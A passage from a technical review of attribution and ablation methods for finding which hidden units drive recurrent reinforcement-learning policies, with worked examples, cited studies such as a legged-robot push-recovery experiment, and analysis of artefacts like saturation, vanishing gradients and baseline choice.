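Better estimates have extended the method to larger networks. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) applies it to foraging controllers with up to 100 elements. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses it to trace how units contribute to large outputs such as images and text. The recurrent controllers in these studies are still small compared with current policies, and they were evolved, whereas most policies today are trained with gradients.

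Besides requiring a lot of computation, Shapley values depend heavily on badly damaged networks. Because the formula weights every set size equally, half the weight in a unit's Shapley value for a 128-unit policy falls on networks missing at least 64 of the other units. Lin and colleagues' agents fell to chance once enough units were removed, and restoring a single unit in that range would usually reveal very little. The hidden states of such damaged networks are also the least like those seen in training. For a trained policy, it may be more informative to remove small groups of units that seem to do the same job, then compare the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. If removing the group does far more damage than that sum, its members were compensating for each other's loss.

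## Attribution: scoring hidden units with gradients

Ablation requires a separate test for every unit or group of units, while gradients approximate the results with less computation. After the network computes an output, a single backward pass of backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, measures that output's sensitivity to every hidden unit. The resulting scores may miss the components that matter when someone actually changes them, as *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes of language models.

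A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a unit, whereas an ablation usually changes the unit by a large amount. A gradient score therefore predicts what an ablation would do, and confirming that prediction requires running the ablation.

### Three scores

Let $F$ be the quantity to explain, such as the logit difference between two actions, and let $h_j$ be the value of hidden unit $j$. The simplest score is the gradient,

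$$G_j = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}$$

which is the rate at which $F$ changes when only unit $j$ changes. It ignores the unit's current value, so a silent unit can have a high score just because $F$ would react strongly if the unit became active.

Gradient times activation multiplies the gradient by the unit's distance from a baseline $h'_j$, the value that stands for the unit's absence:

$$A_j = (h_j - h'_j)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}$$

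With a baseline of zero, the score $A_j$ is the activation times the gradient. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) relates this score to ablation, using language models. Replacing $h_j$ with $h'_j$ lowers $F$ by $A_j$ plus an error that depends on how much the gradient changes between the two values. When $F$ is a weighted sum of the units, the gradient is constant, so the score is exact.

Integrated gradients deal with a changing gradient by averaging it along a path. The analyst moves the whole hidden state in a straight line from the baseline $h'$ to its actual value $h$:

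$$I_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\big(h' + \alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the analyst computes the gradient at about ten points on the line and takes the mean. The scores of all units then add up to $F(h) - F(h')$, apart from a small numerical error. This property, known as completeness, doesn't guarantee that any one score equals the effect of removing that unit.

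For the earlier three-unit policy, with values (0.9, 0.5, −0.2) and weights (2, −0.1, 1), gradient times activation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give scores of 1.8, −0.05 and −0.2 when the target is the logit difference. The two methods give different scores when the target is the probability of the first action, because that probability is a nonlinear function of the logit difference.

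| Unit | Gradient | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Actual fall when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.260 | 0.377 | 0.387 |
| 2 | −0.014 | −0.007 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| 3 | 0.144 | −0.029 | −0.042 | −0.027 |

Integrated gradients come much closer than gradient times activation to the actual effect of removing unit 1, which moves the policy a long way along the curve. Gradient times activation is closer for units 2 and 3, whose removal hardly moves the policy. The gradient alone makes unit 3 look half as important as unit 1 and gives it a positive score, although removing it raises the probability.

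### How well the scores predict ablation

Most comparisons of these scores with ablation come from feedforward networks. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced a score called conductance and applied it to an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern in different places. Conductance resembles integrated gradients, except that the analyst gradually changes the input image and the hidden units change as a result. For each of 100 images, they switched off the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time, and recorded how much the predicted label's logit fell.

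These falls correlated at 0.92 with gradient times activation, 0.79 with conductance, 0.487 with a path-averaged gradient that left out the activation, and only 0.07 with activation alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test favours gradient times activation, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. That bias less easily explains the low correlation for activation alone, which agrees with the earlier point that an active unit need not be relevant.

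Averaging gradients along a path isn't always worth the extra computation. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path that the layer follows as the input changes. They then simultaneously ablated a tenth of the neurons in one layer of a digit classifier and compared the effect with the sum of the neurons' scores. Gradient times activation and integrated gradients had almost identical errors, though integrated gradients took about 40 times as long to compute. Shrikumar and colleagues advise against expecting the same result elsewhere.

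In language models, gradient scores can match measured effects much less closely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient scores for connections with the measured effects of replacing them. The scores explained only 27% of the variation in those effects and were about twice as large. However, a few components may cause most of the error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, so measuring those four directly would remove most of it.

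A common compromise is to score every unit with gradients and then ablate those with the highest scores. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) does this for neurons that keep a language model repeating itself. The procedure is efficient, and the ablations reveal which high-scoring units are irrelevant, but it misses relevant units with low scores because they are never ablated. For an LSTM with 128 units and short episodes, an experimenter can ablate every unit. Gradients save more work in larger networks, such as the Sokoban agent with its 9,600 units.

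### Choosing the target

Scoring units by their effect on the chosen action's logit can give a high score to a unit that has no effect on the action probabilities, because raising all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, a unit with an activation of 1 and a weight of 3 on each of two actions scores 3 for either logit but 0 for the difference between them. Shrikumar and colleagues removed this shared effect by subtracting each neuron's mean contribution across all outputs. *Explain Your Move* (2019) applies the same principle to game-playing agents, scoring input features by their effect on the action being explained beyond any effect they have on all actions.

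When there are more than two actions, the analyst also has to pick an alternative to compare the chosen action with. A unit's score depends on that alternative, because the unit may separate "left" from "right" but not from "jump". Robot policies often output continuous quantities, such as a motor's torque, instead of logits, and the target is then the torque itself.

Attribution can also target the value estimate, but this doesn't show whether a unit affects the actions. *Understanding RL Vision* applied attribution from a hidden layer to the value estimate of a memoryless agent that played CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. This showed which objects made the agent expect success or failure. Editing the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws then raised the share of levels it lost to them from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other causes hardly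 changed.

Only the edit showed that the feature the researchers found through the value estimate also guided the agent's actions. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.2% of levels to them, more than the edited agent did, so the edited agent must still have had some other way of detecting buzzsaws that the attribution had missed.

### Baseline, time and pooling

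Like the replacement value in an ablation, the baseline determines whether a unit gets credit for a constant value, which it does with a zero baseline but not with a mean baseline. Using a baseline from another episode addresses a narrower question, such as why the agent turned left in this episode but right in the other.

Recurrence adds a choice that feedforward networks don't have. The analyst can differentiate the target at step $t$ with respect to the hidden state at the same step, which covers only the readout path. To include the recurrent path, the analyst goes back $k$ steps with the chain rule:

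$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial h_{t-k}} = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t-k+1}}{\partial h_{t-k}}$$

In an LSTM, each step back involves both the hidden state and the cell state, and the two have separate scores.

A T-maze policy with two units illustrates the difference. Unit $m$ stores the signal and copies itself from step to step. Unit $r$ takes half of $m$'s previous value, and the logit difference at the junction is $4r$. With $m$ at 0.9, $r$ is 0.45 and the logit difference is 1.8. These are the scores (gradient times activation, zero baseline) for the decision at the junction:

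| Unit | State at the junction | One step earlier | Ten steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| $r$ | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

A single-step score gives all the credit to $r$, and a score for any earlier state gives it all to $m$. Adding up the scores over the 20 steps before the junction would give $m$ a total of 36, although the logit difference is 1.8, because the sum counts the same stored signal at every step. Scores for different steps are alternative ways of dividing the credit for one decision, so adding them makes long-lived memory look more important than it is.

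Averaging signed scores over many decisions can hide relevant units. If a unit favours "left" in half of the episodes and "right" in the other half, its signed scores average to zero, although its absolute scores show that it matters in every episode. Cancellation can also occur within a single score if the target combines several steps, because a unit's effect on the current action may offset its effect on later ones. *AtP* (2024) traces the near-zero scores of some relevant neurons in language models to a similar cancellation between direct and indirect effects.

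All of these gradients are computed through the policy alone, with the observations held fixed, so they leave out the effect of an agent's action on what it sees next.

### A walking robot that recovers from a push

*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient scores against ablation in a recurrent policy that controls a simulated four-legged robot. Every 20 milliseconds, the policy receives 176 numbers describing the robot's motion, its joints, its commanded speed and the ground beneath it, and sends a torque to each of 12 joints. These observations pass through two feedforward layers into an LSTM with 128 units, and a linear layer converts the LSTM's output into torques. A separate network estimates the value, so training shaped the policy's hidden units only to produce actions.

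Rush and colleagues trained the robot on rough terrain with small random pushes. They then pushed it sideways with a force of 3.5 times its body weight for 80 milliseconds, just as its left front and right hind feet touched the ground. Policies trained without the rough terrain, the random pushes, or both rarely or never recovered from pushes this strong. The robot trained with both nearly always recovered, by swinging its right hind leg outward and taking a wide step, so they used the torque at the right hind hip as the target for attribution.

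They computed gradient times activation for three sets of 128 numbers: the hidden state leaving the LSTM, which goes to the motors, and the hidden state and cell state entering it from the previous step. They ranked units by how much their scores in the first stride after the push differed from their scores in normal walking. This ranking favours units that respond to the push over units that only keep the legs moving. To ablate a unit, they held it at its average value over a normal stride throughout the robot's response.

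Four units in the hidden state leaving the LSTM stood out, and holding them fixed cut the recovery rate from 100% to 42%. The scores also identified sensory inputs that mattered for recovery, namely sideways velocity at the start of the response and the body's roll later on. Setting the velocity signal to zero eliminated recovery, and zeroing the roll signal reduced the rate to 55%.

The scores did less well for the states entering the LSTM. Rush and colleagues compared fixing units in order of score with 400 trials in which they fixed random units, eight at a time, until they had fixed all 128.

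| State | Effect of fixing random units | Effect of following the gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|
| hidden state leaving the LSTM | largest | much more harmful than random |
| cell state entering the LSTM | intermediate | slightly more harmful than random |
| hidden state entering the LSTM | smallest | less harmful than random |

In the last row, the ranking did worse than picking units at random. In their discussion, however, Rush and colleagues describe the targeted and random results for both incoming states as not significantly different. They suggest that the ranking was of little use for these units because the units have little influence on the hip and so have small scores.

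The random trials revealed seven cell units that were important for recovery, only two of which had stood out in the gradient ranking. For each cell unit, the researchers calculated how often the robot recovered in the trials where that unit was fixed, and these seven had noticeably lower rates than the rest. The estimates are noisy for the smallest sets, since a set of eight includes any given unit in only about 25 of 400 trials. The researchers then fixed all seven together, and recovery fell from 100% to 3%. Other ablations of cell units approached that level only when nearly all 128 were fixed.

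According to Rush and colleagues, the other five matter to recovery without driving the hip. This is plausible because recovery involves more than one joint and more than one moment, so a score for a single torque captures only part of it. The other 121 cell units remained active throughout, so the test shows only that the seven are necessary as a group.

When Rush and colleagues fixed all the recurrent units at their averages, the robot still walked, at 1.6 instead of 2.0 metres per second. The LSTM still passed current observations to the motors, which was evidently enough on flat ground. The number of relevant units in this policy therefore depends on which behaviour is measured. The robot needs none of its recurrent memory to walk, but walking at full speed depends on the memory as a whole. For recovering from a push, seven cell units are jointly indispensable, and four units, some or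 all of them different from those seven, strongly influence the leg that makes the recovery possible.

Even "recovering from a push" is too broad. The intact robot recovered 98% of the time from a push at the start of its stride, but only 5% of the time from one 200 milliseconds later. An experimenter who used the later push would find almost no relevant units, because the recovery rate could hardly fall any further.

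These results come from one trained policy, one reflex and mainly one push. A second policy with the same architecture might use more or fewer units for the recovery. The researchers also did not test a score for the whole recovery, so the failure with cell units may come from choosing the hip as the target rather than from using gradients.

### Gradients through a simulated game

One way to include effects that pass through the environment is to replace the environment with a neural network. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes an attempt to do this for a CoinRun agent with a recurrent hidden state. The researchers kept the agent's weights fixed and trained a second network to imitate the game, so that gradients could run backwards through both networks from an action to earlier observations, hidden states and actions. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*,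 a set of slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, outlines the same approach.

The researchers first looked for game sequences that maximized or minimized a single hidden unit's activation. For most units, the sequences made no clear sense to them. Sequences that did the same for a weighted combination of units were easier to interpret, and one combination appeared to respond to buzzsaws. When the agent jumped over a buzzsaw, both the image of the buzzsaw and this combination contributed to the jump, according to the gradients. The draft also reports that when the researchers replaced the buzzsaw combination with one that responded to boxes, which the agent can safely land on, the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often.

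The draft gives no figures for this result, not even the number of hidden units that affected the actions, and its statistics are still marked "TODO". A unit can strongly affect the agent without representing anything a person would recognise, so the draft's remark that most units are hard to interpret isn't evidence that they are irrelevant. The simulator is also limited because the researchers removed the game's backgrounds to make it easier to imitate. The simulated agent always took its most probable action, so the gradients do not cover the less likely actions that a real agent sometimes samples.

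### Scoring a unit by its effect on return

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces integrated policy gradient, which requires neither a learned simulator nor a single action as the target. It relies on the technique reinforcement learning uses to train policies when the reward cannot be differentiated.

Let $J$ be the expected return. It is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its return. Changing a hidden unit changes the probabilities of the episodes, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The log-probability of an episode is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, plus terms for the environment that don't depend on the hidden unit once the actions are known. This gives

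$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; h_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\,A_t\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the chosen action turned out than the policy's average. The method then averages this gradient along a path from a baseline and multiplies it by the unit's distance from the baseline:

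$$\mathrm{IPG}_i = \sum_t (h_{t,i}-h'_{t,i})\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t;\, h'_t+\alpha(h_t-h'_t)\big)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\,A_t\right]d\alpha$$

The baseline is usually zero or the unit's mean. The last step is to average the scores over a set of episodes and rank the units.

Suppose a policy takes the first of two actions with probability 0.8, and only that action earns a reward of 1. The advantages are then 0.2 for the first action and −0.8 for the second. For a unit with weight $w$ on the logit difference, the gradient of the log-probability is $0.2w$ for the first action and $-0.8w$ for the second. The score is the expected product of gradient and advantage, $0.8(0.2w)(0.2) + 0.2(-0.8w)(-0.8) = 0.16w$, which is the rate at which the expected reward changes with the unit's activation. If both actions earned the reward, both advantages and the score would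 be zero, even if the unit strongly affected the choice.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on language models: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each piece of text the model writes counts as an action, and the reward reflects the quality or correctness of the final answer. In one test, the method ranked features, which are directions in the model's activity that a separate network had extracted. Setting the top-ranked features to zero lowered accuracy on a set of math problems from 63.0% to 28.8%, while zeroing random features lowered it to 59.8%. On a test that did not involve reasoning, zeroing the top-ranked features reduced performance slightly less than zeroing random ones.

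They also compared the ranking of individual units with one from ablation. The top 5% of units under the two methods overlapped by 30.5% in Qwen and 24.6% in the DeepSeek-trained model. The overlap with ablation was 9.1% and 6.6% for ordinary integrated gradients, and 6.4% in both models for random choice. Using return as the target clearly helped, but the resulting top 5% still missed about 70% of ablation's top units in Qwen and 75% in the DeepSeek-trained model.

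The method would need to be changed for a recurrent policy, because each term in the formula differentiates the probability of an action with respect to the hidden state at the same step. The advantage accounts for later rewards, but not for the unit's effect on later hidden states. In the two-unit T-maze policy, $m$ would get a score of zero, because it affects no action until its content has moved to $r$. A version for recurrent policies would need to add the gradients of all later actions with respect to each hidden state, and would then have the double-counting problem described above.

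### Finding units that contribute together

A ranking shows which units matter but not which of them act together. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) use the scores to look for groups of units that act together. They first compute integrated gradients for the hidden units on each of many inputs. For image networks, they use the largest logit as the target and add up the scores of all units in each channel, which gives a table with one row per input and one column per channel.

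They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each row from a small number of recurring patterns. If $c$ is the list of contributions for one input, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$c \approx D z$$

where each column of $D$ is a pattern, which Melander and colleagues call a mode, and most entries of $z$ are zero. A mode assigns a weight to every channel, and its most heavily weighted channels form a group that tends to push the output together.

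The main tests used ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, and 50,000 photographs. In every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and the concentration increased towards the output. The concentration index is based on the same ratio as the effective number of units. The modes also predicted the effects of ablation. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels with the largest weights in two modes destroyed most of the network's ability to recognise the spider but left other classes largely intact. Removing channels chosen from patterns of activation was less effective.

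Melander and colleagues also applied the method to small convolutional models of the retina and to ViT-B, an image transformer, where targeted ablation worked less well. All of these networks are feedforward. In a recurrent policy, each row of the table could be one time step, so modes would be groups of units that repeatedly support the same kind of decision. The analyst would still have to decide how far back to trace each contribution, and a mode found from single-step scores would leave out units that only store information.

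Separating positive from negative contributions would matter for convolutional policies such as the Sokoban agent. In the early layers of ResNet-50, the same channel often made large positive contributions at some places in the image and large negative ones at others, which would cancel in a plain sum and make the channel look irrelevant. Melander and colleagues therefore separate the two, but their modes use only the positive contributions. A channel that stops an agent from taking a bad action would not appear in any mode, although removing it could change the agent's behaviour as much as removing a channel that supports a good action.

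## How attribution scores can create or hide sparsity

Scores unrelated to a policy can, by chance, give an effective number of 45 for 128 hidden units. If a study gets the same figure from gradient times activation, that alone is not enough to conclude that about a third of the units drive the agent's choices. Other artefacts can make a decision that depends on one or two units look as if it depended on twenty.

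### Concentration by chance

Random scores are never equal. If the scores of 128 units are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx 128\cdot\frac{(\mathbb{E}|s|)^2}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]} = 128\cdot\frac{2}{\pi} \approx 81$$

and the top tenth of the units hold 26% of the absolute total. A plot of these scores from largest to smallest would show a clear peak and a long tail, although the units differ only by luck.

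Multiplying each unit's gradient by its activation makes the scores more uneven, because a few units happen to have large values of both. If the two are independent Gaussian draws, the factor $2/\pi$ becomes $(2/\pi)^2$, the effective number falls to about 52, and the top tenth of the units hold 39% of the total. The effective number also varies more between draws, mostly from 40 to 65, so a value of 45 would not be unusual.

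Contributions will look sparser than activations even if gradients and activations are unrelated, because random contributions have an effective number of 52 and random activations have one of 81. This may explain part of the difference that Melander and colleagues found between the two in their image classifier. It would not explain why removing the channels they identified impaired classification of one class and largely spared the others.

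The chance level also depends on how the analyst combines scores from different decisions. The table assumes 100 decisions with independent activations. In one column the gradients also change at random between decisions, and in the other they stay fixed, as they do for the logit difference when the policy head is a single linear layer.

| Scores used | Changing gradients | Fixed gradients |
|---|---|---|
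| one decision | 52 | 52 |
| absolute value of the mean score | 81 | 52 |
| mean of the absolute scores | 126 | 81 |

So an effective number of 75 would be strong evidence of sparsity in one cell of this table and no evidence in most of the others.

Real activations are not Gaussian, since many LSTM units sit near zero or near their limits, and this shifts the chance level again. A better comparison keeps the measured gradients and activations but shuffles which gradient goes with which unit. If the real scores are more concentrated than the shuffled ones, large gradients tend to coincide with large activations. The shuffle can't detect sparsity that comes from the gradients alone. If only five units have any weight in the policy head, the shuffled scores will be just as sparse as the real ones. Detecting that kind of sparsity requires a comparison with another network.

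### Saturation

An output is saturated when increasing its input further barely changes it. For example, at $h = 1$ the output $\tanh(4h)$ is 0.999 but its slope is only 0.005, so gradient times activation gives the unit $h$ a score of 0.005. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give it 0.999, and setting the unit to zero lowers the output by the same amount.

Whether this error creates or hides sparsity depends on which units are saturated. Suppose policy A has one unit that acts through $\tanh(4h)$ at $h=1$ and ten units that each add 0.05 to the logit difference, while policy B has ten units that each act through $\tanh(4h)$ at $h=1$ and one unit that adds 0.5.

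| Policy | Effective number, gradient times activation | Effective number, measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 10.8 |

Gradient times activation makes the sparse policy look distributed and the distributed policy look sparse. Integrated gradients match the measured effects here because each unit acts independently of the others. But when either of two units can saturate the output alone, integrated gradients split the credit between them, even though removing just one barely changes the output.

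LSTM policies are prone to saturation because their gates have to be close to 0 or 1 to block a signal or let it through. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes gradients that vanish because a gate has saturated from gradients that vanish over many steps of recurrence. Vanishing from saturation can cause gradient-based attribution to miss a unit that protects another unit's memory.

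Suppose a unit at $h = 1$ holds a forget gate at $\sigma(5h) = 0.993$. Over 20 steps, the memory keeps 87% of its original value. The unit's gradient times activation at any one of those steps is 0.03. Setting the unit to zero at that step drops the gate to 0.5 and lowers the final memory by 0.43. Setting it to zero at all 20 steps leaves about a millionth of the memory.

The analyst can detect saturation by adding up the scores and comparing the sum with the change in output from the baseline to the real hidden state. In the $\tanh$ example, the sum is 0.005 and the change is 0.999. Agreement is weaker evidence that saturation is absent, because errors for different units can cancel. Saturation isn't always the main problem, since gradient times activation did well in Dhamdhere and colleagues' image classifier.

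### Targets that include a shared term

A unit that raises every logit equally can distort both the ranking of units and the measure of sparsity. Suppose one unit adds 3 to every logit, while ten others each add 0.3 to the chosen action's logit and nothing to the rest. For the chosen action's logit, the effective number of units is 3.6, and the unit that never affects the choice ranks first. That unit scores zero if we instead use the difference between the chosen action's logit and another action's, and the effective number rises to 10.

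Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state that adding the same function of the input to every logit of a classifier can change the logits' gradients in any way without changing the output probabilities or the training loss. The same algebra applies to hidden units. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that removal tests measure the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in a logit.

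Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect in VGG19, a feedforward image classifier. They summed the activations across channels at the top left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit. This left the classifier's probabilities and the heatmaps computed from them unchanged, but heatmaps computed from the logits now highlighted the top left corner of the image, whether it showed a football, a maze or a dog.

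Further training would not remove the added term, since it has no effect on the loss. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) similarly notes that training does not constrain how image features relate to an equal shift in all the logits. An ordinary policy could therefore keep a shared term that arose by accident, although a penalty on large weights would shrink it. Lerma and Lucas added theirs deliberately, so their experiment does not show how large such terms usually are.

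Agents trained by Q-learning can be expected to have a large shared term. Each output estimates the future reward after one action, so all the outputs rise together when the situation is good. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods of scoring pixels on four feedforward agents of this kind. Most of the methods regularly marked the on-screen game score as important. The score is a good sign of how well the game is going, but it may be of little use in choosing the next move. The exception was the method from *Explain Your Move*, which isolates effects on the chosen action. None of the maps the researchers inspected from this method highlighted the score.

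### Fading through time

The gradient of a decision with respect to an earlier hidden state is a product with one factor for each step in between. If the factors are below 1, the product shrinks towards zero, and units that stored information early on may seem irrelevant.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) tested this on supervised LSTM classifiers in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their artificial sequences had 100 steps and 100 features of random noise. They marked the class by adding 1 to a block of features and steps or subtracting 1 from it. They measured how well a gradient map of the input overlapped with that block, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

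| Steps containing the block | Classifier's accuracy | Overlap of map and block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 |

Only the middle row isolates the artefact. With an early block, the LSTM had barely learned the task, so there was little for the map to show. With a middle block, the classifier was nearly always right, so it must have used the block, yet the map missed it entirely. The overlap measure is strict, though, since a modified LSTM with direct access to all earlier inputs, which shortened the gradient's path, still scored only 0.124 on the same test.

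The researchers found the same bias in LSTMs that used brain scans to identify what people were doing. They added scans from a rest period after each task. Classifiers trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so those scans contained no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the features that the LSTM's map ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period.

*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) extended the tests to ten artificial datasets and six attribution methods. For a standard LSTM, all six methods had lower average precision than random scores, although integrated gradients did better than plain gradients. All six beat random scores for a convolutional network. The researchers also trained the LSTM to give the same output when they masked inputs with small gradients. This removed the bias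 towards late steps in a separate test on three datasets, but average precision across the ten artificial datasets remained below that of random scores.

Gradient scores sometimes work on recurrent networks. In the same study, removing the words with the highest gradient scores lowered an LSTM's predicted probability for a film review's sentiment by 0.200 on average, compared with 0.056 for random words. The network read each review in both directions, so words near the beginning were only a few steps from one of its two final states.

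The 2019 paper's explanation also overstates how inevitable fading is. Its approximate formula multiplies the gradient at every step by the forget gate, the output gate and the slope of $\tanh$. In the LSTM equations, however, only the forget gates scale content as it passes along the cell state. The output gate and the $\tanh$ apply only when the network reads the content out. With a forget gate of 0.98 and an output gate of 0.5, the paper's formula leaves less than a millionth of the gradient after 20 steps, while the cell-state path leaves 67% before readout. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) reports that sensitivity grows as a network retains information for longer, because more of the step-by-step terms remain large enough to matter. A long-memory policy could therefore have large early gradients.

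A low score for an early state can also be correct, because the network may have forgotten what it stored. Fading is an artefact only when the information survives and the gradient does not. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) makes this distinction between retaining information and retaining a gradient. A single unit that acts as a latch shows how far they can diverge:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(3h_t)$$

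The unit moves from any positive value to about 0.995 and stays there, and from any negative value to −0.995, so it could store the T-maze signal for as long as the corridor lasts. But its slope at 0.995 is $3(1-0.995^2)$, or about 0.03, so the gradient falls to 0.03 after one step, 0.001 after two and less than $10^{-14}$ after ten. An attribution computed ten steps back would give a score of practically zero to the only unit that stores the signal.

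The latch is reliable, and its gradient vanishes, because small changes to the unit's value have no lasting effect. If something halves the value, the unit recovers within a few steps. It loses the signal only if a change brings the value to zero or reverses its sign. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes the general case, in which a system with two stable states works as a robust memory but its learning signal disappears.

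Exact integrated gradients should solve this problem, because the scores have to add up to the full change in output, but numerical approximations can fail badly. Over ten steps, almost all of the latch's response occurs when its starting value is very close to zero, where the gradient is as high as $3^{10}$, or 59,049. Sampling at the midpoints of ten equal intervals between zero and 0.995 misses that range and gives a score of almost exactly zero instead of 0.995. Including zero as one of 11 equally weighted points would give a score above 5,000. Comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output would reveal either error.

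*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the chain of gradients when attributing the decisions of video classifiers built from selective state-space layers. In these layers, the input sets the coefficients of a linear update to the state. The method expands this recurrence at the point where the classifier reads the state, and traces each input's contribution in a single forward pass. It doesn't apply directly to LSTMs, because their hidden state passes through nonlinear functions at every step.

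The simplest check for an LSTM or GRU policy is to overwrite a unit at an early step with its value from an episode that had the opposite signal, then see whether the later action changes. Another gradient-free check is to remove the input from a whole period. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) did this with a trained recurrent classifier by setting either the early or the late part of its input to zero. The network could classify some inputs correctly from either part alone, and its reliance shifted from early to late steps during training. Scores that favour late steps may therefore be accurate for a fully trained network.

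### Baselines

In the T-maze policy from the ablation section, unit $u$ is constant and unit $v$ carries the signal. With a zero baseline, both units have an absolute score of 1.8 and the effective number is 2. With a mean baseline, $u$ scores 0 and the effective number is 1. The zero baseline also represents a state that never occurs, since $u$ is never zero.

Changing the numbers a network uses to represent the same information can have a similar effect. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers with identical outputs, one receiving pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero gave different attribution maps for the two networks, while plain gradients and integrated gradients from a black image gave the same maps for both. Similarly, adding a constant to a hidden unit in a policy and adjusting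 the later biases to compensate would change the unit's zero-baseline score without changing the agent's behavior.

Ablation also requires the experimenter to choose a replacement value, so it can't settle which baseline is right. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how quickly an image classifier's output fell as they replaced the highest-scoring pixels. The ranking changed considerably with the replacement, and they proved that this happens even in a linear model. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the best methods when the test replaces pixels with zero, but not when it adds random noise, where plain gradients are among the best.

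If a study scores units against a zero baseline and then checks the ranking by setting units to zero, some of the agreement comes from using the same replacement twice. The check is more convincing if the ablation uses a different replacement. Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off among existing replacements, because those that removed more information produced images less like the ones the network normally sees.

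In the 2021 study by Ismail and colleagues, the measured drop in accuracy depended on how high-scoring pixels were removed, even for handwritten digits, whose black background is known to carry no information. Accuracy fell along a different curve when the pixels were replaced with black, when they were replaced with the average pixel value, and when the network was retrained after the replacement. Hidden units have no equivalent of a black background, and the closest substitute is their values at the same step in other episodes.

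### Pooling over an episode

Most steps of an episode may involve no real decision. In a T-maze with a long corridor, the agent might walk forward for 199 steps and choose a direction once. Suppose one unit has a score of 2 at the junction and zero everywhere else, while 20 other units have scores of 0.05 at every step.

| | Score of the junction unit | Score of each other unit | Effective number |
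|---|---|---|---|
| at the junction | 2 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| averaged over 200 steps | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20.4 |

When the scores are averaged, the unit that determines success ranks last of the 21, and a sparse decision looks distributed. Taking absolute values prevents signed scores from cancelling, but it would not help here because these scores are all positive.

Taking each unit's highest score instead of its average would find the junction unit, but it would also pick up chance peaks, which get higher as the number of steps grows. It is safer to group steps by what the agent is doing, such as walking or choosing a direction, and report the effective number for each group. Someone who doesn't know in advance which steps matter could select those where the two most probable actions lead to very different returns.

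When the target is a probability, averaging also gives little weight to confident decisions. With two actions, the gradient of the probability contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so an undecided step counts about 25 times as much as a confident one with the same activations and weights. An agent that has learned its task well will be confident at most of the steps that matter. Using the logit difference as the target removes this weighting.

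### How often checks change the conclusion

No study measures how often such checks overturn claims about hidden units in recurrent policies. The nearest evidence comes from pixel scores in feedforward game-playing agents. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, which show how much each part of the image matters to the agent. Only three of the claims (7%) had any further experimental evidence.

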